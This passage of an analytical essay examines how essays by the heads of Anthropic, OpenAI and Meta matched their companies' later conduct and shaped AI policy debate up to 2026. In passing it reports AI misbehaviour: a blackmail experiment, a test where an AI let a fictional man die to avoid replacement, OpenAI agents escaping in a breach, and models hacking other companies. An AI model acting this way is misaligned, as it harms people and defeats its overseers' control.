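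The change was also smaller than the word "slow" suggests. Amodei wanted companies to keep training new models but to take enough time to make each one safe, and he expected that progress would "still seem fast". His plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, much the same access as employees. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its rivals.
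2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The law makes some of this coordination difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

Between his September and November essays, Politico published an AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. According to The Next Web's October report, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would have let the government block a model only after showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite that part.

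The draft may be better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than either essay, because the company wrote it for legislators and did not expect the public to read it. But a lobbyist may propose a weak bill because she thinks Congress would reject a strong one, so Anthropic may have wanted more than the draft proposed.

In November, Amodei called for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the most advanced models. He also wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, strongly agreed with him on this. Anthropic's public position on state laws was much clearer in November than in October.

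### What Anthropic gave up

Amodei backed up the November essay with some action. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to allow time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks, which would be about half of a three-month lead, "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

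But outsiders did not know Anthropic's original schedule, so they could not tell whether the company had been ready to start earlier. Evaluators with employee-like access could check. By November Anthropic had begun to work with such evaluators, and this may be the better signal even if the company sacrificed less for it than for the delay. Letting people inspect its work and report what they find is much riskier for a company that breaks its promises than for one that keeps them.

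Anthropic also adopted a trial waiting period. After training a model that advances the state of the art, it would wait 14 days before using the model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei had suggested 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. A company that acts alone bears all the disadvantages of waiting, so it is reasonable for it to wait less time than it would ask of everyone, but two weeks is not much time to discover a subtle flaw.

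In January, Amodei wrote that the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons accounted for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Nothing required companies to keep such filters, and he worried that competitors would save money by removing theirs.

These sacrifices may have been limited. Amodei himself noted that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it openly disagreed with the American government about AI policy, so the dissent clearly did not ruin the company, though it may not have helped. He published the November essay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when the company had already sold its shares to the public.

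His strategy for the industry, which he calls the "Race to the Top", also makes Anthropic's sincerity harder to judge. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, which then usually become more interested in that practice. If this works, good behaviour attracts talented staff and everyone becomes a little safer. But a company that cared only about talent would then adopt the same practices.

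Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced by circumstances. His more basic objection is that Anthropic must stay near the front to pull its rivals towards better practices, which encourages them to build superintelligence faster. In his view, even the standard at "the top" is woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that leading the field speeds it up, but he believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

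### OpenAI and the order of Altman's two steps

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman put alignment first and cheap, widespread access second. In July 2023, OpenAI had pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team, which was to work out within four years how to align superintelligence. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. OpenAI moved other members to different groups and continued alignment research, but closing the team gave readers of the essay a reason to want more than a sentence about priorities.

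OpenAI moved quickly to widen access to its models. In August 2025 it released two that anyone could download and run. The following month it launched Sora, an app with a feed of short AI-generated videos. Less than four months earlier, Altman had used social media feeds as his example of misalignment. He wrote at the launch that he knew how addictive such a service could become, and described ways to prevent this. A reader could see the app as an attempt to build a better feed, or as a sign that his example had little effect on OpenAI's choice of products.

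Neither product was superintelligent, so neither broke the plan in the essay. OpenAI could release almost anything in 2025 and 2026 without departing from the order of Altman's steps, because he had named no level of capability at which releases must stop.

The Hugging Face breach is better evidence about the first step. OpenAI had missed several warnings before the breach but, to its credit, later published a detailed account. Admitting such a failure hurts a company, but the attack was already public, and staying silent might have hurt OpenAI more if someone else had traced it.

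That month a large group of AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI research. The 1,171 signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They wanted the means to slow down, because each company and country is under pressure not to do so alone, but they did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

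Altman went further in September. He and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown the day Amodei made it, Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had worked at both companies, accused them of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The accusation gave Altman a reason to agree in public whether or not he intended to act.

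Altman could agree that everyone should slow down without slowing OpenAI, but his support still had some value. A company that fears losing a race needs to know whether its rivals would accept a common limit, and Altman had now said that he would like one. If OpenAI later fought such a limit, opponents could quote him. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the agreement a rare moment but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

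Nobody could have predicted this from *The Gentle Singularity*, where Altman presented rapid progress as something people would get used to.

### Meta's open models

In his July 2025 letter for Meta, Zuckerberg seemed to announce a decision when he wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In AI, "open source" often describes models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are available for anyone to download. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and change it. Meta had made its name in AI by releasing weights while its main American rivals mostly kept theirs secret. The word "choose" implied that Meta would not release everything, so many readers concluded that it would keep its best models to itself.

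They were right for about a year. On 10 August 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer and promised to release those of a version of Muse Spark, its more advanced model, within weeks. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) described this as a return to the open strategy that had once set Meta apart. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, described Muse Glimmer as a group of models small enough to run on a laptop.

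In *The Future is for Everyone*, the letter he published that day, Zuckerberg called for "balance of power as the foundation of safety". This is a large change from his 2025 letter, in which he treated safety as a reason to hold some models back and set it against the wish to empower people. In the later letter, he treated safety as a reason to release models, arguing that the greatest danger comes from a few institutions controlling superintelligence and that wide distribution therefore makes people safer.

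He also wrote that he did not understand why anyone who thought AI would eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would "rush to build that future". This is a fair challenge to Amodei, who answered much the same question the next month. Amodei wrote that if careful companies did not build AI, people would lose its benefits or authoritarian powers would get it first.

Seven months before Zuckerberg's letter, Amodei gave reasons to doubt that a balance of power would be enough. Companies train their systems in similar ways, so many systems could fail in the same way at the same time. Most might derive from a handful of base models. And when attacking is easier than defending, as he thinks it is in biology, a few dangerous systems can do great harm even if good ones outnumber them. Distributing a single open model widely does little about the first two problems, since every copy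 starts with the same flaws.

Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, criticised the letter on similar grounds. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* reported that he pointed to at least three recent cases of AI models, including Meta's own, hacking other companies. He asked what made Meta think that it, or anyone, could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". A balance of power may restrain people who want to misuse AI, but it is not evidence that anyone can control the AI. Aguirre wanted governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development and to favour controllable tools.

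Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future criticised Meta but agreed with Zuckerberg that open models matter, because people need them for protection when AI can hack voting systems or the computers that pay out benefits. He thought only Meta would gain if everyone used its models, and he hoped for as much competition as possible. In his view, releasing weights does little to spread power if one company designs every model people use.

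Muse Glimmer is a poor test of whether Meta had been "careful". A small model poses less danger than a large one, and a company that trails its rivals loses little by releasing a model they have already surpassed. The Inquirer noted that Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The weights of Muse Spark are a better test because, once they are released, Meta cannot take them back if someone finds a dangerous use for them.

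Zuckerberg offered one new safeguard. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release met them. This could become credible evidence that Meta prioritizes safety if the directors ever refused a model he wanted to launch. However, Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who refuse.

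### Which essay predicted conduct best

It is fairer to test each essay by imagining what a reader would have predicted from its text alone on the day it appeared. Readers who already know what happened can easily find a sentence in each essay that seems to foretell it.

| Essay | What she could have predicted | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Anthropic will keep talking a lot about risk | Correct |
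| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Amodei will want democracies to scale up AI quickly | Wrong from September 2026, when he asked companies to slow down |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | OpenAI will solve alignment before it spreads superintelligence | Too early to tell |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | OpenAI will make AI cheap and widely available | Largely correct |
| *Personal Superintelligence* | Meta will build personal AI helpers and glasses | Correct |
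| *Personal Superintelligence* | Meta will keep some models closed | Correct at first, then partly reversed |

On catastrophic risk, *Machines of Loving Grace* predicted its author's conduct best. Amodei made a plain statement that his later actions could have contradicted, and he lived up to it. Altman's statement about alignment cannot be proved wrong until superintelligence exists, and Zuckerberg's promise to be careful is compatible with either closing or opening his models. Zuckerberg's short letter predicted his product plans very well. The personal agent and glasses he described in 2025 were still central to those plans a year later.

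Amodei's success is modest, though, because he predicted only more talk. None of the essays indicated that Anthropic would let outside evaluators in or delay a model, or that Altman would support a slowdown. The essays also added little to what people already knew. Someone who had read none of them and expected each company to carry on as before would have predicted that Anthropic would warn about risk, that OpenAI would get its products to as many people as possible and that Meta would release open models. That person would have missed Meta's closed year but otherwise done about as well as someone who had read the essays.

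## How phrases from the essays entered policy debate

Lobbyists and ministers can repeat a phrase from an essay they have not read, even if the essay predicts little about a company's conduct. Four phrases from the essays were short enough to spread this way: Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", Altman's "Intelligence Age" and "intelligence too cheap to meter", and Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence". Amodei's is the easiest to trace in official records.

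### How the country of geniuses became a foreign power

Amodei introduced the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in October 2024 to think about how fast science could advance. In that passage, he did not ask which government would have authority over such a country.

Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model, and some people concluded that American limits on chip exports had failed. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that the limits now mattered more:

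1. AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will require millions of chips, and companies will most likely build it in 2026 or 2027.
2. American companies will have enough chips. China's own chips cannot compete soon, so export controls decide whether it gets millions of good ones.
3. If it does, both powers will have "countries of geniuses in a datacenter", and China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses.
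4. If it does not, only the United States and its allies will have such systems. Their lead might last, because AI can help build better AI.

Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses" sounds like a description of a very large research institute, but it suggests a cold war when there are two such countries. He wrote in a footnote that he wanted China to share in AI's scientific and medical benefits, and only wanted to deny it military dominance.

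He defended the phrase as "very evocative" in a February interview with Schneider (2025) for the podcast and newsletter *ChinaTalk*. He asked what 10 million people, each a Nobel-level expert in every field, would do to national power. His answer included faster science, but also drone swarms and intelligence analysis. He also told Schneider that American companies could use part of a lead over China for safety work, though he admitted the plan "may be futile".

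The same month, after the AI summit in Paris, Anthropic compared the coming systems to "an entirely new state" appearing on the world stage. It used the phrase again to warn that the labour market could undergo its largest change in history. The comparison suits both arguments because it raises diplomatic concerns about a new state and wider concerns about millions of tireless new workers.

### Anthropic's submission to the White House

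In March 2025 Anthropic (2025) answered a White House request for ideas for a national AI plan. It called the country of geniuses "a useful conceptual framework" and referred officials to Amodei's essay. Its requests included:

- tighter export controls, including on the H20, a chip made for sale to China, and on orders of fewer than 1,700 advanced chips, which buyers in many countries could place without review
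- government testing of American and foreign models for national security risks
- classified channels between AI laboratories and intelligence agencies
- 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, about half the capacity of all American nuclear reactors
- a search for every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, so that agencies could add AI to it

The image of a rival "country of geniuses" supports the requests to guard chips and secrets, but it gives little support to the request to put AI into the tax office. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that last request because it sells AI to the government.

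The submission also lists only four of the six properties that Amodei attributed to powerful AI. Anthropic left out the millions of fast copies and their ability to work together, which make the system comparable to a country rather than to one brilliant employee. An official who read only the submission would not have learned what the comparison to a country was based on.

In its public summary of the submission, Anthropic also left out Amodei's caution about dates. It cited his essay for the statement that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", although he had given 2026 only as the earliest date.

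A commenter on a repost of Anthropic's recommendations wished the company had told the government that accidents could happen even if nobody misused AI. The commenter compared AI to a car, which needs seatbelts and perhaps a speed limit as well as tests. Anthropic did ask for a study of how to keep control of "highly agentic models", but it gave far more space to adversaries. Jones (2025) followed that emphasis in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, introducing the proposal to Semafor's readers as part of the race with China.

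### What legislators repeated

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the phrase in testimony to Congress in June 2025 to introduce "powerful AI" (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). He then asked for export controls, federal testing and faster use of AI by government agencies. He also discussed accidents, citing Anthropic's blackmail experiment as his example.

In the opening statements and first rounds of questions, the legislators used their own imagery, and none took up Clark's phrase. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the hearing transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, records the chairman, John Moolenaar, speaking of "the space race of the 21st century" and a new Cold War. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and asked Clark about another test, in which an AI let a fictional man die to avoid being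 replaced.

In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Mowshowitz found some of the questions excellent but complained that most of the discussion assumed that what mattered was democracy beating authoritarianism. Clark had encouraged both the assumption and the excellent questions by saying that America could win the race and that winning would not be enough.

In January 2026, Amodei turned his phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" into a warning in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Fortune (2026) led its report with his suggestion that such a country might be the most serious national security threat in a century, and Axios also used the phrase to explain his fears.

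Three days after the essay appeared, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath quoted it in the House of Lords. According to Hansard (2026), the record of the British Parliament, he described powerful AI as systems "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". In the essay, those words describe the inhabitants of the imagined country, which Hunt did not mention. He argued for an international moratorium on superintelligence, although Amodei had called a substantial slowdown untenable in the essay. The Bishop of Hereford, who also wanted a moratorium, cited Amodei's optimism about "machines of love and grace", a slight misquotation of the earlier essay's title, "Machines of Loving Grace".

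A month later, in a speech available on GovInfo, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted Amodei's description of AI as "a general labor substitute for humans". Hunt and Sanders both chose a plain statement of what AI could do. A politician who wants to alarm people about killer viruses or lost jobs may have little use for a metaphor he must first explain.

| Use of the phrase | Export controls | Speed | Caution |
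|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei on DeepSeek, January 2025 | His main request | None | None |
| Amodei's interview, February 2025 | To widen the American lead | Some acceleration | Spend part of the lead on safety |
| Anthropic on Paris, February 2025 | Govern the chip supply chain | Governments should act faster | Enforce openness about safety plans |
| Anthropic to the White House, March 2025 | Tighten them | More power, more federal use | Test for security risks |
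| Clark in Congress, June 2025 | Strengthen them | More federal use | Test for misuse and accidents |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | Deny China chips | None | His main subject |

Every use in the table comes from Amodei or his company. Journalists repeated the phrase, but that is different from a senator or an official choosing it to make an argument.

### What the three nouns suggest

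The word "country" suggests borders, an army and national interests, so it makes listeners think of national security. Other governments can threaten a country, trade with it or sign treaties with it, but they cannot do this with copies of a model, whose only government is the company that runs them. The image therefore draws attention to the Chinese government and away from AI companies in San Francisco. Amodei corrected for this in 2026, when he named AI companies among those that might seize power.

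In the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", the word "geniuses" suggests discoveries and cures. It also implies all-round ability and good judgement, though real systems are much better at proving theorems than at some everyday tasks. "Datacenter" makes the systems sound contained, because a datacenter is a building with an owner, a lock and a power switch. e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision* compared the phrase to the genie in a bottle, a story in which the bottle matters mostly because somebody opens it. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents got out without anyone releasing them.

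### The Intelligence Age

Altman's phrase "the Intelligence Age" makes AI sound like a period of history, which governments can only prepare for, rather than a product they can regulate. Historians named the Stone Age long after it ended, but Altman named his age at its start, while people could still influence it.

OpenAI used the phrase "the Intelligence Age" in its own submission to the White House, a week after Anthropic's. Citing Altman, it presented this age as the next leap in prosperity. It used the phrase to introduce a case for fewer rules, asking the government to protect people's access to AI from autocratic states and from layers of law and bureaucracy.

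It acquired a darker neighbour in August 2026, when OpenAI's new Strategic Futures team launched a blog called *Intelligence Age*. In the first post, Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, called concentration of power the largest and most serious long-run risk from AI. His argument starts from what rulers have always needed:

1. A state needs soldiers, police and officials, and it pays them with taxes on what people earn and produce.
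2. Rulers therefore depend on the cooperation of a great many people, who can bargain for rights in return.
3. Autonomous machines could replace the soldiers and officials, and data centres could produce the revenue.
4. Rulers would then need the public much less, even if elections continued.

Altman's 2024 essay offers no solution to the problem Ball raises, because its remedy for unequal access to AI is to build more computing power. A state funded by data centres needs its citizens less as those data centres grow, so abundance could make that problem worse. Ball writes that no amount of economic growth is worth the loss of people's long-run autonomy.

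He does not want to spread power as widely as possible either, because a world where anyone can easily harm millions would also be badly balanced. He wants people to be able to use AI anonymously in many settings, but also wants someone to be able to trace an AI's dangerous actions to a responsible human. He admits that his principles conflict to some extent.

The blog's name is weak evidence of Altman's influence. According to a note under the post, the team renamed the blog to avoid confusion with the AI Futures Project, a separate non-profit, and Ball speaks only for himself. He never mentions Altman's essay.

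### Too cheap to meter

The third phrase is much older than OpenAI. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same speech, which resembles the abundance essays, he predicted an end to famine, fast and safe travel, and much longer lives as science overcame disease.

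Electricity did not become too cheap to meter. Uranium costs little per unit of power, but someone still has to pay for the reactor, the safety systems and the power lines. Historians still argue over whether Strauss was referring to ordinary reactors or to fusion, which no power station yet uses.

AI could repeat part of this history. The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen very fast, which is better evidence than Strauss had. But Amodei wrote in his DeepSeek essay that companies put the savings into smarter models and spend more than before. If the price of a task falls tenfold and people order 20 times as many tasks, the total bill doubles. Last year's models could become nearly free to use while the newest stay expensive, and curing diseases or winning wars may depend on the newest.

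In September 2024 Altman told Axios that the phrase was "not a literal statement, but it's a nice aspiration". Nine months later he went further, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* that what it described was "well within grasp".

The nuclear comparison can support opposite policies. Amodei lists nuclear power among the technologies that regulation or misplaced fear held back. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who testified beside Clark, told Congress that a hands-off approach to nuclear energy may have led to an accident, and that regulators then overreacted. He concluded that sensible federal rules for AI now could prevent a similar overreaction.

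### Personal superintelligence

Zuckerberg's phrase "personal superintelligence" combines a word that frightens legislators with one that reassures them. Beall warned Congress that superintelligence in the wrong hands could destroy electric grids and create incurable viruses. In the Lords debate, Lord Strasburger feared that a small group could use it to make most people politically powerless. The word "personal" suggests something like a personal computer, which its owner can switch off, and makes superintelligence sound like a matter of consumer choice rather than public safety.

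The word "personal" can describe something that belongs to its user, such as a personal computer, or someone who works for someone else and can resign, such as a personal trainer. A helper that runs on Meta's machines is more like the trainer. The word fits better if Meta releases a model that people can run at home. A moratorium of the kind Hunt wanted would stop development of any superintelligence, including one its maker calls "personal."

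### In defence of short pictures

Members of the Lords had four minutes each, which left little time to define terms. Lord Tarassenko joked that an intelligent speech on superintelligence in that time would take "a superhuman effort". He used a five-level scale from Google DeepMind instead of a metaphor. The scale separates systems that excel at one thing, such as predicting protein shapes, from general ones. He used it to argue for testing and against a moratorium, which he thought unenforceable. The scale is more precise than the phrase "a country of geniuses", but it gives people less sense of why the subject matters.

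Legislators will use images of AI whether or not AI companies supply them, and Amodei's "country of geniuses" at least conveys the number and ability of AI systems, which *The Matrix* does not. Ball points to a better precedent in the founders of the United States, who borrowed the language of orbits and attraction from Newton's physics when they designed a government whose parts would check one another. The metaphor helped them work out a mechanism. Amodei's phrase can do the same if it leads officials to ask who governs the country and how anyone would know what its inhabitants were doing.

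### Whether any decision changed

The use of a phrase in a hearing does not show that it changed a vote. The White House received 10,068 relevant responses to its request, according to NITRD, the federal research programme that published them. Officials therefore probably heard many of the same proposals from other people. When the plan came out in July 2025, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission, and praised the plan's support for energy permits and federal use of AI. Of Anthropic's requests, those two depend least on the image of a rival country. Anthropic still listed strict export controls as a next step.

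Anthropic mostly failed to get what it wanted on chips. The administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, a month after Anthropic had asked for this in its submission, but reversed the decision within months. Anthropic had also wanted to lower the 1,700-chip limit for orders without review, but in May the administration announced that it would scrap the whole rule containing that limit.

By January 2026 the government was allowing Nvidia to sell China the more powerful H200 chip. Matt Pottinger, who had written an article on chip controls with Amodei a year earlier, urged Congress to reverse that decision. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, Pottinger (2026) compared the sales to handing over submarine technology and a prototype fighter jet. His written testimony does not use the phrase "country of geniuses."

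## Did the essays help turn policy from safety to opportunity in 2025?

Anthropic lost most of its arguments about chips, but the essays could still have made government officials more hopeful and less worried about AI in general. Officials talked a great deal about keeping advanced AI safe in 2023, but by 2025 they talked mostly about winning a race and enjoying the benefits. The first abundance essays appeared in between.

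### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain called the first international summit on advanced AI, held in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India chose AI Impact Summit for February 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the same change in what governments discussed, from safety and governance to sovereignty, investment and adoption.

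The American vice president stated the new view most clearly. In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) told the Paris summit that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He promised to keep American AI ahead and free of ideological bias, to use it to create jobs, and to avoid regulation that could "kill a transformative industry". He argued that restrictions would unfairly benefit companies that were already large. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his best-known line, that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

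| Date | Governments and parties | Heads of AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Senate holds a hearing on how to regulate AI | Altman asks for licensing; he, Amodei and Suleyman sign the extinction statement |
| October to November 2023 | President Biden signs an order on AI safety; Britain hosts the Safety Summit | |
| July 2024 | Republicans promise to repeal Biden's order; Britain commissions an "AI Opportunities" plan | |
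| September to October 2024 | | *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* |
| November 2024 | Donald Trump wins the presidential election | |
| January 2025 | Trump repeals Biden's order on his first day in office | |
| February 2025 | Vance speaks in Paris; Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute | *Three Observations*, two days before Vance's speech; Amodei criticises the summit |
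| May 2025 | The Senate holds a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" | Altman calls prior approval "disastrous" |
| June to July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan on 23 July | *The Gentle Singularity*; *Personal Superintelligence*, a week after the plan |

The change was less complete than the new titles suggest. Britain's renamed institute kept working on biological weapons and cyberattacks. *Winning the Race*, the White House's Action Plan, also called for government tests of advanced models for national security risks, research on how to understand and control AI, and checks on orders for synthetic genes. Officials cut back work on some present harms more sharply than work on catastrophic risk, although they gave both much less prominence than growth. The British government said the institute would not focus on bias or free speech, and the White House wanted references to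 misinformation and diversity removed from federal guidance on AI risk.

### What Altman asked the Senate for

Altman's two appearances before the Senate show how much the discussion had changed. In May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and to name the rules they would make. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing records Altman's three proposals:

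1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away.
2. A model would have to pass specific tests before release. One would check whether it could copy itself and escape.
3. Independent experts would audit whether a model met the standards.

He thought the government could decide which systems needed a licence by how much computing power went into them, but he preferred to judge them by their capabilities, such as changing people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He did not want to burden small companies, researchers or open-source developers. When Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not imagine how such a scheme would work, he explained that it was meant for models approaching AGI, not for those of 2023.

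Two years later, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." Fortune (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. The table draws on the hearing transcript, *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), and Altman's prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025).

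| Subject | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval | Licences for the most capable systems | "Disastrous" |
| Safety standards | Government sets tests that models must pass | Industry works them out; government may adopt them |
| Outside checks | Compulsory independent audits | No request; OpenAI tests its own models "relentlessly" |
| What could go wrong | "Significant harm to the world" | "New risk areas" |
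| What government should provide | A new agency | Faster building of data centres and power supply, and legal clarity |

Some of this contrast comes from the questions the senators asked. Cruz described the rules he had in mind as heavy-handed and European, so few executives would have welcomed them. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He also agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should be strictest where the risks are greatest.

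But his position had changed more than these answers suggest. In 2023 he wanted licences to be required as AI approached AGI, which he said might take a long time. In his 2025 statement he was confident that AGI would arrive during Trump's time in office. By his own reasoning, licences had become more urgent, yet he no longer asked for them. He told Schatz that learning more about how the world works had made him "more afraid" that policy could go too far. He may well have meant it, but he did not tell the senators what should replace licences as a protection against the most capable systems.

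He also drew on his essays in his 2025 statement. He predicted "what I call the Intelligence Age" and took two of his three principles of AI progress from *Three Observations*, published three months earlier. He told the Senate that OpenAI wanted to "build a brain for the world" and gave a timetable for agents, discoveries and robots. A month later, *The Gentle Singularity* repeated the phrase and gave a similar timetable.

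Altman was already optimistic in 2023, when he wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that safe AI offers "tremendous possibilities for humanity" (Altman, 2023). He was still optimistic in 2025, but he was asking for chips and electricity rather than a regulator.

### Did the essays come first?

The essays may have helped turn policy from safety to opportunity by persuading officials that AI's benefits mattered more than its dangers. Company heads may instead have been responding to the change, writing what a new government wanted to hear. Or the essays and the policies may have had common causes, such as the American election, competition with China and the need for capital.

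Only two of the essays came out early enough to have had much influence on the policy decisions of January and February 2025. Altman published *The Intelligence Age* 43 days before the 2024 election, and Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* 25 days before it. *Three Observations* came out only two days before Vance spoke at the Paris summit, which left little time for it to shape his speech. Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* and Zuckerberg's *Personal Superintelligence* came out months after the summit.

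The turn from safety to opportunity began before Altman published the first essay. In May 2024, governments at a summit in Seoul promised AI that was "innovative and inclusive" as well as safe. In July, the Republican Party adopted a platform that promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Britain's new Labour government commissioned its plan for AI opportunities. Vance, then a senator, said that month that he worried large companies were talking about the dangers of AI to get rules that would protect them from competitors. In August, OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models.

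No official is known to have cited one of the essays as a reason for the turn from safety to opportunity. Vance did not mention them in Paris, and he criticised AI leaders, saying that many of them "miss the point" when they talk about replacing workers. Cruz based his case for light regulation on the American internet boom of the 1990s. No senator brought up an essay during the opening statements or the first rounds of questions in 2025, even though Altman's written statement included phrases from his own essay.

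At the 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted one of Altman's warnings, a 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered about jobs. He said that the technology could "go quite wrong" only after another witness, the scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that he had not said what his worst fear was. If a senator could take a sentence about extinction as a remark about employment, the far vaguer sentences about risk in the later essays were unlikely to alarm senators.

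The essays could have had influence despite the lack of citations. A minister might have read one, felt more hopeful about AI and never mentioned it. Advisers, donors and journalists may have passed on an essay's ideas without naming it. Nobody can confirm this kind of influence because it would leave no trace. The policy change was also already under way when the essays appeared, so they could at most have strengthened it.

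### Did the company heads follow the politicians?

The second account explains Altman's testimony better than it explains the essays. Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* includes one observer's guess that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes", which had changed a lot in two years. Cruz had given him a reason to do so by complaining in his opening statement that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported what Cruz considered paternalistic rules. An executive who hoped for the committee's help with permits and power lines could easily see which answer it wanted.

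Altman also adapted his promise to his audience. He told the senators that the future could be "almost unimaginably bright", but only if American-led AI prevailed over an authoritarian version. In *The Intelligence Age*, he had made a similar prediction that depended on building enough infrastructure rather than winning a contest between countries.

Altman and Amodei published the first two essays before anyone knew who would win the election, so the timing does not fit an attempt merely to please the winner. Republicans had publicly promised to repeal Biden's order, but Democrats publicly supported it, and waiting six weeks would have shown which side had won.

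Altman's change of position may have mattered more than anything in his essays. In 2023, legislators who favoured licensing could say that the head of the best-known AI company had asked for it. In 2025, he thought prior approval would be a disaster, and opponents of licensing could cite him instead. This gave him some influence, but through his testimony, and after Trump and Vance had already set the new course.

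### What else could explain both

Some of the common causes explain more of the policy shift than others. Trump's victory explains the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI, which he had promised during his campaign, but not France's choices or Britain's opportunities plan, which a centre-left government commissioned before the US election.

American officials had worried about competition with China for years, and DeepSeek added to that worry. Its R1 model came out on 20 January 2025, the day Trump repealed the order, so it cannot have caused the repeal, but it could have influenced later policy. At the May hearing, Cruz asked each witness whether America or China was winning, and Altman thought America led, but by "not a huge amount of time". Among Democrats, Senator Maria Cantwell said she was "all for winning", and Schatz doubted that any Democrat on the committee wanted European-style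 approval.

Governments wanted investment as much as companies did. Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reports that the French organisers hoped the summit would bring money into European AI and make the region a credible competitor. University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025) reports that President Emmanuel Macron promoted an optimistic vision of AI and that Vance endorsed this emphasis. The wish to attract investors gave Macron a reason for optimism that did not depend on American executives' essays. Altman was also asking for investment, and his Senate statement mentions the $500 billion Stargate project, which he had announced with Trump in January.

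The passage of time probably also helped turn policy from safety to opportunity. By early 2025, hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT and no catastrophe had followed. This was little evidence about the safety of stronger systems, but it made the warnings of 2023 look exaggerated to anyone who had expected trouble soon.

Together, these causes explain more than either of the other accounts. They cover countries where policymakers probably didn't have Altman in mind, and they explain how executives and politicians could have begun to sound alike without copying each other.

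### Amodei's criticism of the Paris summit

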